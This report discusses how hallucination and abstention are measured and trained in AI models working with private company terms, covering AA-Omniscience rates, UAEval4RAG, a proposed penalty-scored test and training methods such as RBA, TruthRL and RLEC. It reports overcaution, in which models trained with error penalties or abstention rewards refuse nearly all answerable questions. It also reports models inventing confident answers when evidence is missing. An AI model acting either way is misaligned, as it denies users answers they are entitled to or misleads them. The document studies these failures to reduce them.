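AA-Omniscience is a test of how well models recall public facts and whether they guess when they can't. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, it has 6,000 questions in six fields, which an AI agent wrote from academic and industry sources. One of its measures is a "hallucination rate":

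hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed 59% of the time when it couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did so 55% of the time.

The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra got the second-highest share of questions right, after Claude Fable 5.2. One Artificial Analysis listing gives the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

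A model with a lower rate of wrong guesses among the questions it doesn't get right can still give more wrong answers overall. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on 59% of the other 40, which makes about 24 wrong answers. Another gets 20 right and guesses wrong on 40% of the other 80, which makes 32, so it misleads users more often despite its lower rate.

The rate doesn't reveal over-abstention either. If a model declines a question it would have answered correctly, the number of questions it didn't answer correctly goes up but the number of wrong answers stays the same, so the rate goes down.

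Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives refusals zero. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the first invented model scores 36 and the second −12. If a wrong answer loses 4 points instead, they would score −36 and −108, both below the zero that a model would get for never answering.

AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in the Intelligence Index, the firm's main ranking, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). This is close to Kalai and colleagues' recommendation to put penalties into influential rankings instead of adding more specialist tests. Including the test seems to have had some effect on the ranking, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that Google model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. But GPT-6.2 Astra still came second overall with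 a hallucination rate of 59%, so a high rank does not show that a model admits what it doesn't know.

Figures with the same name may also measure different things. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post listed a 4.2% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. Buyers should find out what each figure counts before comparing them.

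### Generating unanswerable questions

A company needs test questions that fit its own documents. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) describes UAEval4RAG, a method for generating unanswerable requests for any document store. The requests fall into six categories, shown here with invented examples.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Is the account active?" |
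| False presupposition | "Why did we stop producing the RDR?" (The company still produces it.) |
| Nonsensical | "How do I invoice a Tuesday?" |
| Modality-limited | "Show me a photo of the RDR team." (The assistant handles only text.) |
| Safety-concerned | "How can I open a colleague's salary file unnoticed?" |
| Out-of-database | A question on a related subject that no document answers |

For the first five categories, the system picks a passage at random and gives it to a language model, along with a definition of the category and some examples. The model writes a request and explains why it fits the category. The system then uses a second prompt to check the request and the explanation, and keeps only those that pass.

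To create out-of-database questions, the system extracts key phrases from the company's documents, finds recent news articles about those phrases, and has a model write a question and answer from each article. It then searches the company's documents with each question and keeps the question only if none of the retrieved passages contains the answer.

Peng and colleagues checked 100 generated requests for each of two document collections and found that 92% fitted their category. A company could use the method unchanged for most categories, but it would have to write its own questions about private terms, because news articles are a poor source of them.

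The system measures how often an assistant answers, declines or asks for clarification. It also calculates an "acceptable ratio", the share of replies that suit the category of request. For an underspecified request, an assistant may decline, ask for clarification or cover several possibilities. For a modality-limited request, it must say that it can't handle that kind of input or output. A language model marks the replies. The three models that Peng and colleagues tried agreed with human labels of acceptable replies only 81% to 84% of the time, so someone should read a sample.

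Underspecified requests, the category closest to private terms, were the hardest. On one collection, GPT-4o gave acceptable replies to 17% of them, compared with 81% of out-of-database questions. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 30% and 95%. Both models are old, but a company that tests only out-of-database questions could easily overestimate its assistant's performance.

Peng and colleagues also compared three prompts. These are the results on MuSiQue, a collection of questions that require combining facts.

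| Prompt | Right answers to answerable questions | Acceptable replies to unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| Second prompt | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Third prompt | 16.0% | 88.0% |

The second prompt gained 24 points on unanswerable requests and lost five on answerable ones. The third gained two more points on unanswerable requests but lost another 28 on answerable ones. A company that looked only at the last column would choose the third prompt, which is the worst of the three.

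To prevent this, Peng and colleagues combine the two results:

joint score = 0.7 × right answers + 0.3 × acceptable replies

They suggest that each company choose its own weights. But whatever the weights, the formula keeps the old incentive to guess, because a wrong answer and a refusal both earn nothing on answerable questions. If the RDR's definition exists somewhere but the assistant fails to find it, the assistant loses no points by making one up.

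### A test with four versions of each question

A test for private terms should penalize wrong answers wherever they occur. It should also show whether the assistant fails because it lacks a definition, can't find it or doesn't use it. One way to do this is to ask every question in four versions.

| Version | The Larkspur example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No document defines "active" | Ask, abstain or flag a guess |
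| Findable | The RDR guide is in the document store | Search, then answer "No" |
| Given | The prompt includes the definition | Answer "No" |
| Public control | "Did this customer pay its September invoice?" | Answer "Yes" from the billing record |

The control has no private term, so it exposes an assistant that asks or abstains out of habit.

Twenty-five questions make a test of 100 items. They could cover eight codenames, eight acronyms and nine redefined words. A company can invent codenames and acronyms by recombining pieces of real ones, as PhantomBench did, then check that they appear nowhere in its documents. It can create the redefined words by giving new meanings to ordinary ones such as "priority".

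The version of the test with missing definitions needs its own copy of the document store. This copy should leave out the definitions and any old reports that reveal them, but keep the near-miss passages. For most redefined words, the everyday meaning should lead to the wrong answer, or an assistant could ignore the definition and still do well. A small open model can help find questions where the two meanings give different answers.

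In the absent version, a reply of "I don't know" earns zero, and any unflagged answer counts as wrong, even if it happens to be right, because the assistant had no basis for it. Suppose two assistants get these results, shown as right / wrong / abstained.

| Version | Always answers | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 / 25 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 21 |
| Findable | 20 / 5 / 0 | 17 / 2 / 6 |
| Given | 23 / 2 / 0 | 21 / 1 / 3 |
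| Public control | 24 / 1 / 0 | 23 / 1 / 1 |
| Total | 67 / 33 / 0 | 61 / 8 / 31 |

A third assistant abstains on all 100. Each assistant's score is its number of right answers minus c times its number of wrong answers, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Penalty c | Always answers | Selective | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 61 | 0 |
| 1 | 34 | 53 | 0 |
| 4 | −65 | 29 | 0 |
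| 9 | −230 | −11 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong guesses, the assistant that always answers scores highest. The selective assistant scores highest when the penalty is between about 0.24 and 7.6, and above that, the one that never answers does. A company should therefore set the penalty before it sees the results, or it may choose one that suits its favourite product.

The selective assistant's negative score at a penalty of 9 means that it answers too readily for that penalty, not that it is useless for important reports. If it answered only in the given and control versions, it would score 44 − 9 × 2 = 26. Telling it the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would show whether it can adjust.

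The totals also don't show what caused the wrong guesses and needless refusals. The selective assistant declined 10 of the 75 answerable items, but six of those were in the findable version, where the search may have missed the definition. The company should record what each search returned, because better search could fix those six, while a prompt that encourages answering would only produce guesses. It should also score each kind of term separately. If all four wrong answers in the absent version involved redefined words, the error rate for those words would be 44%, not 16%.

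Twenty-five questions per version are enough to find large faults but not to rank similar products. If 4 of the 25 answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between 5% and 36%. Testing more terms would narrow this range more than repeating the same questions, since a model can make the same error every time.

### Crediting questions and flagged guesses

The scores above treat a clarifying question like any other abstention, although it can lead to a right answer. A fairer test would continue the conversation with a scripted user who knows the definition but reveals it only if the assistant asks for it. The test would then score the final answer and subtract 0.1 for the time the user spends answering the question.

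An assistant that asks "What makes a customer active in the RDR?" would get the definition, so a right answer afterwards earns 0.9. An assistant that asks "Could you give me more details?" would learn nothing useful and lose 0.1. By contrast, UAEval4RAG accepts a request for clarification on an underspecified question without checking whether the request would help.

Suppose the selective assistant had asked a good question in the 21 absent cases where it abstained, then got 20 right and one wrong. With a penalty of 4, it would gain 20 − 4 − 2.1 = 13.9 points, raising its total from 29 to 42.9. Some scripted users should reply "I don't know", to check that the assistant then abstains or suggests someone else to ask.

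With this penalty, an assistant that asked every time would lose only ten points per 100 items, but its users would soon lose patience. The company should therefore also report how often the assistant asks in the given and control versions, where it already has everything it needs.

A wrong answer flagged as a guess deserves a smaller penalty than an unflagged one. But if flagging never lowered a score, an assistant would score best by flagging every answer. One solution is to give a right answer slightly less credit when it is flagged, since the reader still has to check it.

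| Reply | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −4 |
| Flagged guess | 0.8 | −1 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance of being right, a flagged guess scores 0.8p − (1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p is more than about 0.56. A plain answer averages p − 4(1 − p), which is higher than the flagged guess when p is above about 0.94. An assistant that knew p and could not ask would therefore abstain below 56%, flag its answer between 56% and 94%, and answer plainly above that.

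A flagged answer should get this treatment only if the flag states the assumption, as in "Larkspur is active, assuming that 'active' means paying," so that the reader knows what to check. The test should score an answer with a generic warning, such as "AI can make mistakes," as if it had no flag.

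## Training a model to abstain when evidence is missing

Developers can use scores like these to train a model as well as to test it. They can also show the model examples of when to answer and when to abstain. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, using a method they call Regime Boundary Alignment (RBA).

### What answer-only training leaves out

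Developers often prepare a model for RAG by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Each example typically has a question, some passages and the right answer. The model learns what to do when the passages contain the answer, but not what to do when they don't. A model that guesses when the answer is missing would do as well on the training examples as one that abstains.

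In an example from Li and colleagues, a notice announces a change of room. The model should give the new room if the notice names it and abstain if it doesn't. A model trained only to answer repeats the old room when the notice doesn't name the new one.

Qwen3 8B, the main model in the study, answered every unsupported question before any training and still did so after answer-only training, so that training didn't create the habit.

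### One question with three sets of passages

RBA trains a model on three versions of each question. The first has passages that support the right answer. The second adds passages that conflict with it or distract from it, and the third has only those extra passages. The model learns to give the right answer in the first two versions and to reply "Insufficient information." in the third. Without the second version, the model might learn to abstain whenever passages disagree.

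Training reduces this quantity, the loss:

loss = ℓ(answer, supporting) + α × ℓ(answer, both) + γ × ℓ(abstention, conflicting only)

Each ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target reply, so it shrinks as that reply becomes more likely. Li and colleagues set α to 1 and γ to 0.5. Setting γ to 0 gives answer-only training, which they used for comparison.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in each of the first two versions, but gives abstention a probability of only 0.01 in the third. The first two terms together add only about 0.21 to the loss, while the third adds about 2.3, so training mostly pushes the model to abstain in the third version. If γ is 0, the loss no longer includes this push toward abstention.

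### Results and controls

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 2,147 of these triplets and tested it on 863 other questions from four public collections.

| Collection | Right with support, answer-only | Right with support, RBA | Answered without support, answer-only | Answered without support, RBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 72.3% | 71.1% | 100% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 65.0% | 63.5% | 100% | 0% |
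| MuSiQue | 70.8% | 71.4% | 100% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | 55.5% | 54.3% | 100% | 0% |

On average, RBA lowered accuracy on supported questions by 0.58 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both went from answering every unsupported question to answering none, and their accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points.

The RBA model almost never over-abstained. About a third of its replies to supported questions did not match the expected answer, but nearly all of those gave a different answer instead of abstaining. The model had learned to abstain when evidence was missing, but not when it misread evidence that was present.

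Three comparisons show that the model had learned more than a general habit of refusing. A model whose abstention examples used passages from unrelated questions still answered 66.6% of unsupported questions, apparently because it had learned to refuse only when the passages were off topic. A model trained only on abstention examples abstained on everything. An untrained model told to abstain did so on most unsupported questions, but answered only 30.1% of supported ones correctly.

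Two of these alternatives did worst on TriviaQA, where the model answered over 99% of unsupported questions whether it was only told to abstain or was trained on unrelated passages. Li and colleagues attribute this to TriviaQA's questions, which ask for single facts that a model may remember. A model might also answer without evidence when a company has redefined a common word, because it can fall back on the everyday meaning.

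### Partial evidence still leads to answers

The training carried over to a different search method. When vector search failed to find the evidence, the RBA model answered only 0.1% of the questions. But it answered 83.1% of questions when the passages included only one of the supporting documents needed to reach the answer. On artificial examples of insufficient evidence, it answered between 76.5% and 99.3%.

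Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognize failed searches but did not learn to judge whether partly relevant evidence is enough. The training data may explain this. In every triplet, the passages included either all of the supporting documents or none, so the model could do well by checking whether any were present.

This is a serious limit for private terms because a search for the Larkspur request will often find the customer's billing record but not the RDR's definition of "active". That is partial evidence, and a model trained with RBA would probably answer from it. The models in *CLADE* made a similar mistake when a page named only a disease's family.

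### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target reply for each example. The model tries several replies to a question, a program or another model gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a simple reward:

reward = +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer

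The middle value matters because the training algorithm compares replies to the same question. Suppose one reply abstains and another is wrong. If both score −1, training favors neither. With TruthRL's reward, abstaining scores higher. If a third reply is right, it scores higher still, so the model also learns not to abstain when it can find the answer.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when given retrieved passages. The right-or-wrong reward gives −1 for anything except a right answer.

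| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL produced about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward did. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 prevented another 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 6.1 right ones, so the model was abstaining too often. Lowering it to −0.5 added 7.5 wrong answers and only 1.1 right ones. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 set the threshold for answering at a 75%, 50% and 25% chance of being right, respectively.

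Training with a fixed reward sets a single confidence threshold for answering, but a company may want one threshold for casual questions and another for board reports. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, which would solve this if models could learn to follow it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a failed early attempt, in which the model refused about as often whatever threshold the prompt gave.

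*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely cause. It uses the same reward, in which a wrong answer scores −p/(1 − p) for a stated target p. Suppose half of the model's replies to a question are right. At a target of 0.5, right and wrong replies earn 1 and −1, and at 0.9 they earn 1 and −9. The usual algorithm subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both pairs into 1 and −1. The model therefore never learns that mistakes are worse at the higher target.

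He et al. removed the division. The huge penalties at high targets then dominated training, so the researchers multiplied all rewards by (1 − p)^b, where p is the target, and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method, called RLEC, abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

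This is one of the strongest results of 2026 because one model could follow many thresholds, but 81% is still below the 90% target in the prompt. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, the accuracy of the model's answers fell short of the target by an average of 38 points, hardly better than the 39 points for ordinary training. Private terms are probably more like these obscure facts than like the mathematics problems on which the method worked well.

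### When training produces refusals

Penalizing errors can also make a model refuse questions it can answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied training data on which a model that answered everything would lose points on average. Such a model can raise its score quickly by answering fewer questions of every kind. Once it almost never answers, it gets too little feedback to learn which questions it should have kept answering.

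Researchers tracked 500 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it still got at least 94% right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the harder questions, the model kept answering. The same drop occurred in a 7-billion-parameter model, which began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

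TruthRL may have avoided this collapse because its penalty was small and its model could answer many of the questions. A company's training data could be riskier. Suppose half the examples lack a definition, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer scores −4. A model that always answers would average 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5 even if it answered the other half correctly, which meets the condition for collapse. Nobody has tested this with private terms.

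Rewarding abstention can also make a model refuse too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a model had to search Wikipedia before answering, and earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the model had no earlier training in searching, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining led it to refuse 99.9% of questions, presumably because refusing was easier than learning to search.

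Zhang and colleagues got better results by first teaching the model to search. They then gave it a smaller reward for abstaining on questions it had often answered correctly before, and reduced the reward whenever it abstained too often overall. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A company that trains its own assistant should therefore make sure the assistant can find and use definitions before rewarding it for abstaining.

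### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also learn to answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence:

reward = r − (q − r)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer brings a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. Damani and colleagues prove that the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting the true probability that it is correct.

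Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, while accuracy was similar (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other datasets, the gap fell less, from 0.46 to 0.21.

This training doesn't cause over-abstention, because the model always answers. The company later sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers that fall below it. Che and colleagues recommend this approach to avoid the collapse, provided that training rewards correct answers more than accurate confidence. Otherwise, a model may gain little from improving its answers to hard questions, since it can score well by saying they are probably wrong.

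Good calibration may still be of little use for redefined words. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 56% of Wu and Xiao's redefined-word questions right. If it had reported 56% confidence on every question, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Training a model to ask

A model that asks for the missing fact can then answer. In 2026, several groups removed information from complete requests to train models to ask for it.

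Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, removed a necessary number from some mathematics problems and trained a model on an equal mix of these and complete problems. The model earned a reward for reporting the gap, which shrank the longer it took, and a larger reward for solving the problem once it had the number. It lost points for requesting information when the problem was complete. Training raised the share of gaps that a 1.5-billion-parameter model detected from 4.6% to 90.8%, and the share of incomplete problems it solved from 1.8% to 61.6%. A prompt warning that information might be missing raised detection only to 45.7%.

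A useful question must also identify what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave their model 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly naming the missing information. They deducted a point for abstaining on an answerable question. "I don't know" would therefore score lower than "I don't have the RDR's definition of 'active'." They report that their 3-billion-parameter model matched much larger ones on unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones.

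In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model by rewarding each clarifying question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigned to the right answer. They added 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, and subtracted 0.3 for failing to do so or for asking about a clear request. On questions about financial tables, their 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones.

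The second figure is worse than it looks because only 16% of the requests in that collection are ambiguous. In 100 requests with that mix, the model would ask for clarification on 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be unnecessary.

The best evidence that such training helps real users comes from image generation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from image descriptions and trained a model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a reference image more closely than the original model did, and with fewer questions. But people can usually describe the picture they want, while an employee may not know how the RDR defines "active".

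### Fine-tuning on company documents

A company could instead fine-tune a model on its documents to teach it the private terms, but this may make the model hallucinate more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned new facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

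Later work is consistent with this finding and suggests possible explanations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model that has learned the RDR's 28-day limit might apply it to another report. The same paper cites a finding that models respond to unfamiliar questions much as they learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples. If those examples all have confident answers, the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions confidently. Training examples that end in abstention might counteract this.

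Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only on correct answers. Without retrieved passages, the model's rate of wrong answers across four collections rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 24.8%.

Fine-tuning on company documents has two further drawbacks, which are inferences and not findings from these studies. First, unlike a glossary, a fine-tuned model needs more training whenever a definition changes, and it may still sometimes give the old definition afterward. Second, it would have trouble matching each definition to the quarter in which it applied.

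Second, a document store can check who is asking before it returns a file, but a fine-tuned model has no such check on what it has learned. If its training data included a confidential plan to drop Larkspur, it might reveal the plan to anyone. The company could train a separate model for each group of employees, but that would be expensive and hard to keep up to date. Most companies would do better to keep the definitions in a glossary and, if they train the model at all, to train it to use those definitions and detect when one is missing.

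### Training examples for private terms

The newer GPT models that Wu and Xiao tested usually follow a definition when given one, so training should focus on teaching the model to recognize when a definition is missing. None of the studies above trained a model on private terms, so the design below is a proposal.

A developer could invent hundreds of companies, each with its own vocabulary. "Active" might require a login within 28 days at one company, a login within 90 days at another, and a signed contract at a third. Memorizing any one definition would not help, so the model would have to read the one it was given. The developer would pair each question with several sets of passages, all including Larkspur's billing and login records.

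| Definition in the passages | Target reply |
|---|---|
| The RDR's | "No" |
| The RDR's and the finance team's | "No" |
| The finance team's only | Ask for the RDR's definition |
| "Customers who have used the product recently" | Ask for the exact period |
| None, but the question is whether Larkspur paid in September | "Yes" |

The third row uses a passage close to the question because unrelated passages worked badly in RBA. The fourth adds partial evidence, which RBA's training lacked. It is uncertain whether a model would learn from such examples to recognize other kinds of partial evidence. The last row discourages needless questions.

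Codenames and acronyms should be fairly easy to teach this way, because the model can see that a term is unfamiliar. Redefined words are harder. Suppose training examples from ten companies contain identical text: Larkspur is paying, it last logged in 35 days ago, and the user asks whether it is active. At seven of the companies, "active" has its everyday meaning and the right reply is "Yes". At the other three, it has a private meaning and the model should ask what it is. Nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups, so no training method can teach the model to tell them apart. The model would learn to answer "Yes" about 70% of the time, or every time if the system always chose the most likely reply.

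Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that identical inputs never have different targets. A developer would have to choose one target for all ten examples, based on how harmful a mistake would be. With a 70% chance of being right and a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, asking is better. The model would then ask about "active" unnecessarily at seven companies, which may be acceptable for a quarterly report but not for casual questions.

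A better solution may be for the glossary lookup described earlier to add a note to the model's input, such as "'Active' has a special meaning in the RDR, but the definition is not available here." The examples would no longer be identical, and the model could learn to ask when it sees such a note, at least for words that the glossary lists.

The developer should test the trained model on companies, words and kinds of missing evidence absent from the training data. If Li and colleagues had tested only failed searches, their model would have appeared to solve the problem.
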